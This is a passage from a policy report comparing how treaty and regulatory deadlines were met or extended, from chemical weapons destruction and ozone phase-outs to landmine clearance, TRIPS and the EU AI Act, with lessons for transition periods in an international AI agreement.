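Giving a new member a compliance date makes sense only if states meet such dates, or at least finish the work eventually. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best-documented test. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. Six states had to finish by 29 April 2007, and none did. The last, the United States, finished in July 2023. But all six eventually destroyed everything they had declared, under inspection, and so did two states that joined after 2007.

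### The treaty's timetable

A possessor state is a party that declared a stockpile for destruction. Within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it, the state must declare what weapons it has, where they are and how it plans to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, then sends inspectors. Under *Article IV*, the state must let them see the weapons immediately and may not move the weapons except to a destruction plant. It must also pay for the destruction and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspections.

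The schedule is in Part IV(A) of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes as *A. Declarations*. It puts the most dangerous weapons, such as those filled with sarin, VX or mustard agent, in Category 1. A state had to start destroying these within two years of joining. It had to destroy at least 1% of them by April 2000, 20% by April 2002, 45% by April 2004 and the rest by April 2007. It had to destroy weapons based on other chemicals (Category 2) and unfilled munitions (Category 3) within five years, in equal yearly amounts.

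The schedule starts slowly because states first had to build and test their destruction plants. Because it uses percentages, two rivals with stockpiles of different sizes would disarm at the same relative pace. This probably mattered to the United States and Russia, which held almost all of the weapons.

The Convention let states delay only the destruction of their existing chemical weapons. It banned making and using such weapons from the first day. The Annex allowed a state to maintain its old weapons but not to replace the chemical or the shell that held it, so each stockpile could only shrink or decay. In the terms used earlier for AI, the Convention deferred one duty but not verification.

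A state that was going to miss an intermediate target could ask for more time if it did so at least 180 days beforehand, but it still had to meet the next target in full. To extend the final deadline, it had to apply by April 2006 with its reasons and a detailed plan. Any extension had to be the minimum necessary and could not run beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after the Convention took effect. During the extension, the state had to report on its progress every 90 days.

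### Joining after the ten years

The Convention counts its two deadlines for destroying Category 1 weapons from different dates. A state must start within two years of the Convention taking effect for that state, but every state must finish within ten years of 29 April 1997. Libya joined early in 2004, so it had a little over three years to finish a job for which the first members had ten. The Convention has no special rule for a state in that position, apart from the right to ask for an extension.

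A different rule covers states that joined after April 2007. Article IV requires them to destroy their weapons "as soon as possible", and the Executive Council sets the order of destruction and the inspection procedures. This rule has applied to Iraq and Syria, with very different results. When Iraq joined in 2009, the remains of its old programme were in two bunkers that American-led forces had bombed in 1991. Islamic State fighters captured the site in 2014, and Iraq did not finish destroying the remains until 2018. Syria joined in 2013, and the Council gave it about nine months to destroy its weapons.

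The MIRI draft has no accession clause, and a rule like this one would be a reasonable start. It stops a latecomer from claiming the founders' full period, and it allows a short deadline where the work is easy. But it also gives the Council wide discretion. Forty-one states share that discretion in the OPCW, whereas only two would under the MIRI draft.

### Eight stockpiles

Most of the tonnages and extension dates in this table come from *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

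| Possessor state | Declared stock, in tonnes | Original deadline | Extended to | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | No extension | July 2007 |
| South Korea | Under 2,000 together with India | April 2007 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | Under 2,000 together with South Korea | April 2007 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400 | April 2007 | April 2012, in several steps | January 2018 |
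| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2007 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 | April 2007 | April 2012 | July 2023 |
| Iraq | Quantity not specified | As soon as possible | Not applicable | March 2018 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | June 2014 | No extension | January 2016 |

The figure for India and South Korea comes from subtracting the other countries' shares from the OPCW (2023) total of 72,304 tonnes for all declared stockpiles. This leaves less than 2,000 tonnes for the two together, so the estimate of about 2,000 tonnes each that the journal article cites cannot be right for both. South Korea is so discreet about its former weapons that the OPCW does not name it. The decision that gave it more time, *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006), refers only to "A State Party".

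India and South Korea were the only two states to meet their extended deadlines. India finished about a month before its extended deadline and almost two years after the original one, which its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention generously describes as "well before the scheduled time fixed by OPCW".

Albania had a tiny stock and finished destroying it only ten weeks late. The government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge having the weapons until 2003. Two days before the deadline, it told the Executive Council that it would not finish in time, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It never asked for an extension, so it was technically in breach.

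Libya began destroying its mustard agent in October 2010, but a heating unit failed the following February. The uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began at about the same time, and a UN embargo then blocked delivery of the replacement part. Work did not resume until 2013. Libya destroyed the last of its mustard agent early in 2014. In 2016, other countries shipped its remaining chemicals to Germany for destruction, partly for fear that armed groups would seize them.

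### Why the two largest were late

The United States had started destroying its chemical weapons before the Convention existed. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the stockpile by 1994. The expected cost was about $2 billion, and the final cost was around $40 billion. The weapons were at nine sites, eight of them in the continental United States. Congress later prohibited moving them between states, so the army had to build a plant at every site.

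The army preferred to incinerate the weapons. Many people who lived near the depots feared that toxic chemicals would escape through the chimneys. They campaigned, went to court and challenged environmental permits. In 1996, a year before the Convention took effect, Congress withheld money for incinerators at the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, until the Pentagon had studied alternatives. The Pentagon eventually chose to neutralise the chemicals with water or caustic solutions. The Colorado plant began operating in 2015 and the Kentucky plant in 2019.

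By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its Category 1 weapons, but the remaining 10% took more than eleven years. The last incinerator finished in January 2012, and the country destroyed almost nothing for the next three years because the other two plants were not ready.

Russia's main problem was money. It had the largest stockpile and joined during a long economic crisis. It told the other parties that it would need foreign help, and the help was slow to arrive. Germany paid for much of the first plant, which opened at Gorny in December 2002, more than two years after Russia should have destroyed its first 1%. The United States agreed to fund a large plant at Shchuchye, but Congress withheld the money for two years, partly because it doubted that Russia was paying its share or had declared everything. In 2002 the G8 countries promised up to $20 billion over ten years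 for disarmament projects in the former Soviet Union, including the destruction of chemical weapons. Shchuchye opened in 2009. The last Russian plant opened in December 2013, after the final deadline had passed.

Once the plants were built, Russia destroyed its weapons quickly. It destroyed about 4,000 tonnes in 2011, raising its total from 49% to 60% of the stockpile. At that pace it would have finished around 2015, but it finished in 2017.

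The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told members in November 2011 that Russia and the United States would be late for reasons "not anticipated during the negotiations", according to the OPCW's text of his speech. That is a fair description of Russia's poverty, but the United States had reason to expect difficulty. When it ratified the treaty in April 1997 and accepted a ten-year limit, Congress had already blocked incineration at two American depots, and nobody had chosen another method.

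Russia needed an extension for its first intermediate target, destroying 1% of its stockpile, and did not reach it until April 2003. Russia and the United States both needed extra time for the 45% target. The other members therefore knew years in advance that the 2007 deadline was unrealistic, but they could offer little except more time, since nobody in The Hague could shorten an American permit dispute.

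An AI agreement could face similar delays if members had to build shared facilities for their chips, since neighbours might object to those too. A government that asked for several years to stop a training run could not cite the chemical weapons delays as a precedent, because it would have nothing to build.

### The vote of December 2011

By the autumn of 2011 it was clear that the United States and Russia would miss the April 2012 deadline, and Libya had given notice that it would too. The treaty allowed no further extension and had no procedure for a state that was still destroying its weapons after the final date.

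The parties could have treated the delay as a violation. Article XII of the Convention lets them suspend a state's rights in the organisation, recommend joint measures against it or, in especially grave cases, refer the matter to the United Nations. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Executive Council did not think this was workable. Before any suspension, the Council would have had to ask the late states to correct the problem by a certain date, which it never did. Russia and the United States could each have used their veto if the matter had been referred to the UN Security Council.

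The members instead used the Conference's general power to oversee the treaty. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), adopted on 1 December, set out what would follow if the director-general confirmed that the date had passed. Each late state would finish "in the shortest time possible" and name its own planned completion date. It would report to every regular session of the Executive Council and once a year to the Conference, and invite a delegation to visit its plants. The director-general would report separately on progress, based on what the inspectors had seen.

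The decision contains no penalty and does not use the word "violation". It accepts that the delay was unrelated to the three states' commitment to disarm. The Council was to "consider and note" their dates, which gave it no power to reject one as too late.

The Conference adopted the decision by 101 votes to one, although it normally acts by consensus. The Council had voted 39 to one. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) lists the countries on each side, and all three late states were among the 39 that voted for the terms governing their own delays.

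Iran cast the only vote against. It wanted the decision to recognise non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a very short limit for the remaining work and call a special conference to review progress. Iraq had killed thousands of Iranians with chemical weapons in the 1980s, which gave Iran an unusual claim to be heard. But in his speech, Iran's ambassador attacked only the United States and did not mention Russia, which had far more left to destroy. The American ambassador called the speech a "political rant", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline*. Sergey Batsanov, who had led the Soviet and Russian delegation in the Convention's negotiations, thought that Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme.

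Batsanov defended the decision, saying in effect that the parties had wanted to show that the delay "did not go unnoticed" but had little desire to punish Russia and the United States, and that it was better to let them get on with the job. This was probably the best result available, because a penalty would not have sped up construction of the Kentucky plant and might have given either government an excuse to stop cooperating.

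Iran was right, though, that the decision let the late states set their own deadlines. The Council insisted that the timetable was not open-ended, and the outcome partly supports that claim. The United States planned to finish by 30 September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and finished twelve weeks early. Russia first named December 2015 and missed it by almost two years. The American date, which left a wide margin, was more accurate than the treaty's because planners had based it on real plants and a chosen method.

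The Convention set an absolute limit, apparently in the hope that this would be enough. When two powerful members missed it, the others had to improvise a response with those members present. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by specifying in advance what happens when a state misses its final deadline.

### Syria's schedule of months

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 14 September Syria acceded to the Convention, and on the same day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove its chemical weapons.

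The Convention would not formally bind Syria until 14 October, so Syria promised to apply it provisionally at once. The Convention has no clause allowing this, but no party objected. The Executive Council set a timetable on 27 September, and the UN Security Council made it compulsory that night. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the Convention was in force for Syria.

Syria had until 1 November to destroy its equipment for making and filling chemical weapons, and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate everything else. It met the first deadline but then missed several interim deadlines for taking the chemicals to the port of Latakia, which it blamed on the civil war. The last shipment left on 23 June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea that summer, and companies in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016.

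Syria's declared stock left the country within the nine months, though destroying all of it took another year and a half. The work went quickly partly because most of the stock was liquids in large containers, so workers did not have to drain hundreds of thousands of old rockets and shells, as they did in the United States. Other countries also supplied the ships, the plants and most of the money, and nobody had to build an incinerator next to a Syrian town.

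But the declaration was false. From 2014 an OPCW team tried to reconcile what Syria had declared with what inspectors found, and the government kept changing its account. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights for hiding and using chemical weapons, a penalty they had never seriously considered for lateness alone.

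In February 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that it had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. Syria's UN representative told the Security Council that by June 2026 the authorities had supported 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). But the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the fighting in the region.

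The main discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several places outside the 26 locations Syria had declared in 2013 (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the old programme, including senior military and political officials (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, citing Syria's OPCW ambassador, Mohamad Katoub, for the number).

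In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that in August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such work in the country since 2014. More such work will probably follow. France told the Security Council that the find was only beginning to show how much Assad had hidden. In the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Katoub doubts that Syria will ever be able to give a completely accurate declaration.

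Something similar had happened in Libya on a smaller scale. In November 2011, a few weeks after Gaddafi's death, the new government declared chemical weapons material at two sites that he had kept secret. In both countries, a change of government exposed the hidden stock. The inspectors deserve credit for refusing to certify Syria's declaration, but for more than ten years they could not show what was missing.

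This is a more serious failure than the American delay. Everyone knew where the weapons in Kentucky were, and inspectors could count them. In Syria the deadlines covered only the weapons Assad chose to declare, so removing them almost on time revealed little about what was left. An AI agency could make the same mistake with a new member's chip register. If the member moved every declared cluster into a monitored facility by the agreed date, the agency could report full compliance while an undeclared data centre kept running. A fast schedule makes this more likely if it leaves inspectors no time to compare the register with sales records and electricity use.

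### Did the deadlines fail?

Critics of fixed dates can point out that none of the six states with a 2007 deadline met it. Of the five that received extensions, only India and South Korea finished in time, and both had small stockpiles. Russia finished more than five years after the final deadline and the United States more than eleven. The United States took 26 years instead of the ten the treaty allowed, even though it was one of the richest countries in the world and had helped write the timetable.

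The missed deadlines also had no formal consequences. David Koplow, an American law professor, called the United States' delay a violation in the title of a 2013 article, but the treaty's parties never called it one. A government that joins an AI agency could reasonably conclude that a powerful state can miss its deadline, explain why and face no penalty.

Defenders of the Convention point out that the destruction was eventually completed. By April 2012, the two largest stockpiles were well over half gone, and the OPCW expected almost three-quarters of all declared weapons to have been destroyed. By July 2023, all of them had been. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) noted that only four countries were then outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Inspectors watched the work throughout, and there is no record of Russia or the United States using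 a weapon from its declared stock before that stock was destroyed. If the treaty had admitted only states with no chemical weapons, it would have started without these two countries, its most important members.

The second reading is stronger for declared weapons, because the timetable was meant to get rid of them and they were destroyed. But it overstates what the deadlines achieved. Twelve years before the Convention took effect, Congress had ordered the American stockpile destroyed, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of what they had. Both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons because they were old, some of them leaked, and neither army had much use for them. The treaty mainly gave the two governments a schedule, inspectors and a yearly occasion when delays could embarrass them.

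The record is therefore good evidence that willing states can be very late, and that they may still finish if inspectors stay and someone pays. It gives little support to the idea that a deadline can make a state give up something it values. Syria is the closest case, and Assad's government gave up what it declared but kept some of the rest. The declared totals also don't show whether Russia complied fully. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Britain accused it of poisoning a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared. Russia denied the accusation.

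A cautious negotiator would probably conclude from these dates that a state is likely to take about twice as long as the treaty allows if the work requires new buildings, local consent or foreign money. The sample is far too small to give an exact figure, but it would be unwise to approve an AI transition period that is safe only if everyone finishes on time.

### A stored shell does not improve

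The Convention could tolerate delay because the weapons awaiting destruction did not become more dangerous. A mustard shell stored in Kentucky was probably less reliable as a weapon in 2023 than in 2007, and the people most at risk from the delay lived near the depot. An AI model still in training does improve during a delay, and the risk may fall on every other country. The eleven extra years the United States took therefore can't be used to estimate how long an AI agency could safely wait.

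Partial compliance also means something different for AI than for chemical weapons. When Russia had destroyed 60% of its stockpile, it had roughly 60% fewer chemical weapons, so the treaty's percentages measured progress. A company that has moved 60% of its chips into a monitored facility might still be able to train a forbidden model on the rest, only more slowly. If it has deleted nine of ten copies of a model's weights, it still has the model. Intermediate targets for an AI project would have to limit what the company can still do, for example by capping the total computation of its unmonitored chips. The first target would have to take effect before those chips had done enough computation to train a forbidden model.

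## Whether deadlines slip: ozone, landmines, reactors, patents and the EU AI Act

The chemical weapons record may be a poor guide, because few other agreements require a country to build special plants before it can comply. Five other regimes gave countries or companies time to make different kinds of changes. Developing countries mostly kept to the ozone treaty's dates, and three countries that had promised the EU they would close old nuclear reactors closed them all on time. The dates for clearing landmines, for introducing patents in the poorest countries and for regulating high-risk AI in the EU have all moved, some of them several times. But each regime has at least one exception to its pattern, and these exceptions help to show why some dates held and others moved.

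### The ozone treaty's ten extra years

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Article 5 let a developing country meet each limit ten years later than rich countries if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. A poor country could therefore increase its use during the delay, but only up to that low level. An AI agency could similarly cap a new member's total training computation during a transition period.

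The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC use, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate CFCs and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Article 4 gave them a further reason to join, because it required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. The funding and the trade limits began so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

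Rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in mid-1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. Almost all of them met the 2010 deadline, although the members let a few, including China and India, keep using some CFCs in asthma inhalers. The Fund often paid countries in yearly instalments, each of which depended on meeting the target for that year. China received $150 million on such terms to close its CFC factories, and ended ordinary production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

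Russia missed its deadline by almost five years. It was held to the rich countries' deadline of 1996 and had no right to money from the Fund. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop production in time. The World Bank and the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, then arranged money to close the factories, and Russia ended production in December 2000.

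The United States was slower still with methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the members approved because farmers had no practical alternative. For 2005, the United States got permission to use more than a third of what it had used in 1991, largely on crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It received new exemptions every year for more than a decade, though the amounts shrank. The yearly exemption gave American growers a reason to argue that they couldn't afford to change, even though they could.

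Even the success with CFCs was less complete than the official figures suggested. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. No government had disclosed the breach. Later work traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. An AI agency could not count on even this late detection, because a forbidden training run leaves no chemical trace for a foreign laboratory to find.

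Developing countries' next deadline is 2030, when they must stop using HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, except in small amounts for repairing old equipment. In 2007 the members brought this deadline forward from 2040. Governments promised the Fund $965 million for 2024 to 2026 to help with this and with later substitutes.

### Reactors that closed on 31 December

Lithuania's Ignalina plant had two reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl. Slovakia's Bohunice plant and Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant had reactors of other early Soviet designs, which Western experts thought could not be made safe enough at a reasonable cost. The EU made closing these reactors a condition of membership and wrote the dates into the accession treaties. Lithuania had to close one reactor before 2005 and the other by the end of 2009. Slovakia had to close one by the end of 2006 and another by the end of 2008.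 Bulgaria had already closed two and had to close two more in 2006.

Each of the six reactors shut down on 31 December of the last year allowed, so no government missed its deadline or closed a working reactor early.

The closure dates were met despite pressure to extend them. Ignalina produced about 70% of Lithuania's electricity, and in a referendum in October 2008 nearly nine in ten voters chose to keep it running longer, but turnout was just under half, which made the vote invalid. The government asked whether the EU would allow an extension, got no encouragement, and closed the plant.

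The hardest test of the reactor closure deadlines came in January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Russian gas to much of central and south-eastern Europe for about two weeks. Slovakia had closed its second Bohunice reactor days earlier. On 10 January its government announced that it would restart the reactor, and the European Commission replied that this would break the accession treaty. Bulgaria's president called for restarting one of the Kozloduy reactors, and politicians there pointed to a clause in the accession treaty on serious economic difficulties, but the Commission did not agree. The gas returned on 20 January and neither country restarted a reactor, though the outcome might have been different if the crisis had lasted longer.

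The European Court of Auditors calculated in 2016 that EU support for closing and dismantling the three plants would reach €3.8 billion by 2020. The closures kept to schedule much better than the dismantling has. Dismantling at Ignalina was due to finish in 2029, but by 2016 the planned completion date had slipped to 2038. The accession treaties set deadlines for shutting down the reactors but not for dismantling them.

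Poland did worse with a deadline set in the same round of treaties. It had until the end of 2015 to collect and treat its towns' sewage to EU standards, with large EU grants to pay for the works. Years later the Commission was still pursuing Poland over more than a thousand towns and districts that fell short. The government could not meet this deadline with a single order, as it could when closing a power station, because the work was spread across so many places.

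### Ten years to clear a minefield

The Mine Ban Treaty, in force since March 1999, gives each member ten years to clear all antipersonnel mines on its territory. A member that cannot finish in time may request up to ten more years, and can ask again when those run out. The other members decide by majority vote. *Clear mines*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which helped bring about the treaty, explains that extensions were meant for exceptional cases, such as a continuing war. It calls the number granted "alarmingly large" and argues that some countries would not have needed one if they had started earlier or worked better.

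About half of the countries with a mine clearance deadline have finished. Thirty-two had finished by March 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Croatia Declares Former Mined Areas Safe Once Again* (2026), though other tallies are slightly higher. Croatia, the latest, finished 17 years after its original deadline. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, listed 32 countries that still had deadlines. Of these, 26 had been working for 20 years or more, at least twice the time the treaty allows. Only five countries had finished since 2014, when the members set the goal of completing all clearance by 2025.

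Repeated extensions are common. Fourteen countries asked for more time in 2025, including Zimbabwe, whose request was its sixth, according to the Landmine Monitor. Serbia and Guinea-Bissau each made their fourth request in 2024. Cambodia, whose first deadline was 2010, received its third extension in 2025 and now has until the end of 2030. The Star's *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges* (2025) lists a lack of resources and the discovery of more mined land among the reasons for Cambodia's earlier delays.

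Such discoveries make mine clearance very hard to schedule, because a government that promises to finish in ten years doesn't know how much work that will take. In 2024 members released 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land, but 80% of it needed no clearing, because surveyors concluded from records, interviews and visits that it was probably free of mines. In seven countries the known contamination grew as people found unmapped mined land.

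Mine action received $1.07 billion worldwide in 2024, but a third of what foreign donors gave went to Ukraine. Of the 12 treaty members with less than five square kilometres left to clear, five received no foreign money for it. Zimbabwe doubled the amount of land it released in 2024 but still asked for five more years, because it expected less money and fewer clearance teams from 2026.

Clearance has not sped up since. According to figures in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the clearance charity MAG, members and non-members together cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, about 7% less than the year before. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for four-fifths of the clearance. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals in the treaty's history took effect during 2026. The five members that left (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and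 Poland) wanted the option of using mines against Russia and were not trying to escape a clearance deadline.

The treaty's rule on stored mines worked better. Members had four years to destroy their stockpiles, with no extensions allowed. By 2025, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and only Greece and Ukraine were still late. Some of the 94 had also missed the deadline, Belarus by about nine years. But stockpiles are easier to deal with, because a country can count the mines in a warehouse and destroy them in far less time than it takes to search a hillside.

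The two rules also classify lateness differently. The Landmine Monitor calls Greece and Ukraine violators, while a country that has been clearing land for 25 years with the other parties' approval is in full compliance. Counting violations would therefore overstate the treaty's success in clearing mines.

### Patents in the poorest countries

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to grant patents and protect copyright and trademarks. When it took effect in January 1995, it exempted the countries that the United Nations lists as least developed from most of these rules, as IISD's *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs* explains. Article 66.1 set the exemption to end on 1 January 2006, but under the same article, the council in charge of the agreement "shall" extend it for a least developed country that gives good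 reasons.

The exemption was meant to last ten years from 1996, but the council has extended it three times, and it will now last more than 38. In 2005 the council moved the end date to July 2013. In 2013 it moved the date to July 2021, which members agreed to unanimously after some bargaining over the terms, according to Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension*. In June 2021 it moved the date to 1 July 2034, the longest extension so far (UN's *WTO members agree to extend TRIPS transition period for LDCs* (2021)).

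Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that the poorest countries had asked to stay exempt for as long as they were on the UN list and for 12 years after leaving it. They instead got an exemption with a fixed end date, which ends earlier for any country that leaves the list. South Centre (2021), a think tank run by developing countries, complained that talks began late although the request had arrived the previous October. The decision came two days before the old exemption expired.

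It would be unfair to call this extension a broken promise. Patents can raise the price of medicines, and companies in rich countries lose little business when a very poor country does without patents. The members probably extended the date because hardly anyone outside the drug and entertainment industries minded. A member of an AI agency with very few advanced chips might also be given more time.

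The same agreement gave India, a developing country outside the poorest group, until 1 January 2005 to start granting patents on medicines themselves, and no clause offered it an extension. Until then India had patented only ways of making medicines, which let its companies sell cheap copies of foreign drugs. In the meantime it had to accept patent applications and keep them in order until the new law was ready. When India failed to set this up properly, the United States complained to the WTO and won in 1997. The government put the new rules in place by emergency decree in the last week of 2004, and parliament passed the full law the following March.

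### The EU AI Act's extra time

The EU's AI Act is a law that binds companies directly, so its dates are easier to change than a treaty's. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. The bans on practices such as social scoring took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in August 2025.

Models already on the market when the general-purpose rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date the 2026 changes did not move, according to AI Tech Connect (2026). A company that released a model on 1 August 2025 got two years to comply, while one that released a model two days later got no transition period. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, so many of the older ones will probably be out of use before they have to comply. An agency that gave existing models two years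 to meet a safety standard might in effect exempt them.

The rules for high-risk AI, in uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, did not start on time. Stand-alone systems were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026, and systems built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The bodies writing the technical standards were running late, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the main reason for the postponement was that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to follow the rules.

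The Commission first wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, now set at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after the EU published it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems.

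Companies had to plan for August without knowing whether the deadline would hold. As late as May, Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), a page from a firm selling compliance documents, was advising them not to count on a postponement. Companies that followed this advice spent money early that others saved by waiting. The WTO's 2021 decision came just as late. If an agency often extends its deadlines at the last moment, companies will learn to wait for the next extension.

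The Omnibus did not postpone everything. It added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Providers must also mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form, and those with systems on the market before August had until the same day to comply (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027. It is too early to know how many were ready.

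### What separates the dates that held

The table compares the main deadline in each regime.

| Deadline | Outside money | End point | Interim targets | Who could allow more time | What lateness would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in developing countries, 2010 | Most of the extra cost | Factories close | 1999, 2005 and 2007 | The members, for narrow uses | Payments from the Fund, possibly trade | Mostly kept |
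| Reactors in three new EU states, 2004 to 2009 | A large part | The reactor stops | One reactor at a time in two countries | Every EU state, by changing the treaty | Legal action and a quarrel with the whole EU | Kept |
| Mine clearance, ten years from joining | Some, very uneven | Unclear until surveyors finish | Only in a state's own plan | A majority of members | Some embarrassment | Extended again and again |
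| Patents in the poorest countries, 2006 | Little | A law in force | None | A WTO council that must accept good reasons | Nothing while the exemption lasts | Extended to 2034 |
| High-risk AI in the EU, 2026 and 2027 | Little | Checks and documents for each system | None | The EU's own lawmakers | Fines for companies | Moved to 2027 and 2028 |

Money clearly helped with CFCs, since Russia closed its factories once foreign funds arrived. But mine clearance has received large sums for decades and still runs late, and India changed its patent law without being paid to. Lack of money also doesn't explain the delay for American strawberry growers, who were not poor. Money seems to matter most for a government that is willing to comply but can't afford to, which does not describe the governments whose companies train the largest AI models.

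A visible end point seems to matter to whether a deadline is met, judging by how closing a reactor compares with clearing a minefield or building sewers in a thousand Polish towns. Stopping a large training run is closer to switching off a reactor, because one company can do it on one order and electricity use at the site will drop. Finding every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is more like clearing mines, because nobody knows the total at the start and a better search will turn up more. The reactor comparison is weaker when it comes to restarting, because Slovakia would have needed some days to restart its reactor, in full view of the Commission, while a company can resume a paused training run from a saved copy in hours, and at another site.

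Visibility alone also doesn't stop deadlines from slipping. A patent law is about as easy to check as anything a government does, yet the patent deadline has moved three times. A clear end point lets other members see that a state is late, but they also have to care about the delay.

The evidence for interim targets is mixed. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties both had them, but only the ozone treaty's deadlines were mostly met. Interim targets are probably most useful as an early warning of delay. Zimbabwe said in early 2023 that it would finish clearing its mines by the end of 2025, but in June 2024 it called that date unattainable. A binding target for 2023 might have revealed the problem sooner, while donors could still have helped. The Multilateral Fund went further and made each payment depend on meeting the previous target, which is the approach most worth copying.

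The explanation that best fits the five regimes is that deadlines slip when more time is easy to get, and it also fits most of the exceptions within them. To give Lithuania another year, every EU country would have had to ratify a change to the accession treaty. India and the countries with stored landmines had no extension clause. But a simple majority can give a country more years to clear mines, the WTO's council has little choice but to grant a justified request from the poorest countries, and the EU postponed its own rules in eight months. Within the ozone treaty, the chemical with yearly exemptions for ordinary farming stayed in use longest. The main exception is Poland's sewage deadline, which Poland missed even though it was as hard to move as Lithuania's.

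Extension clauses may be partly a result of expected delays, not only a cause of delay. Negotiators tend to omit an extension clause when they expect states to meet the deadline, and to include one when they know the work is uncertain. Nobody in 1997 knew how many mines lay in Cambodia. If the negotiators had refused all extensions, the mines would still be there, and Cambodia would be in breach or outside the treaty.

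It is harder to judge what a late state stands to lose, because most of the penalties were never used. Slovakia risked a legal fight with the EU five years after joining, when it depended on the other members for much else. A developing country that kept buying CFCs risked losing its payments. India had already lost one case at the WTO and could have faced trade sanctions after another. Countries late with mine clearance risk very little, and the least developed countries risk nothing. Under the EU AI Act, nobody was late, because lawmakers moved the date for everyone before it arrived. On this evidence, a credible loss matters about as much as a strict extension rule, but the two usually came together, so five cases aren't enough to separate their effects.

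### Evidence from larger samples

Because these five regimes are well known partly for their deadlines, they can suggest an explanation but not prove one. A fair test would compare the terms of many treaty deadlines, chosen without regard to whether they were met. No such comparison across arms control and environmental treaties seems to exist.

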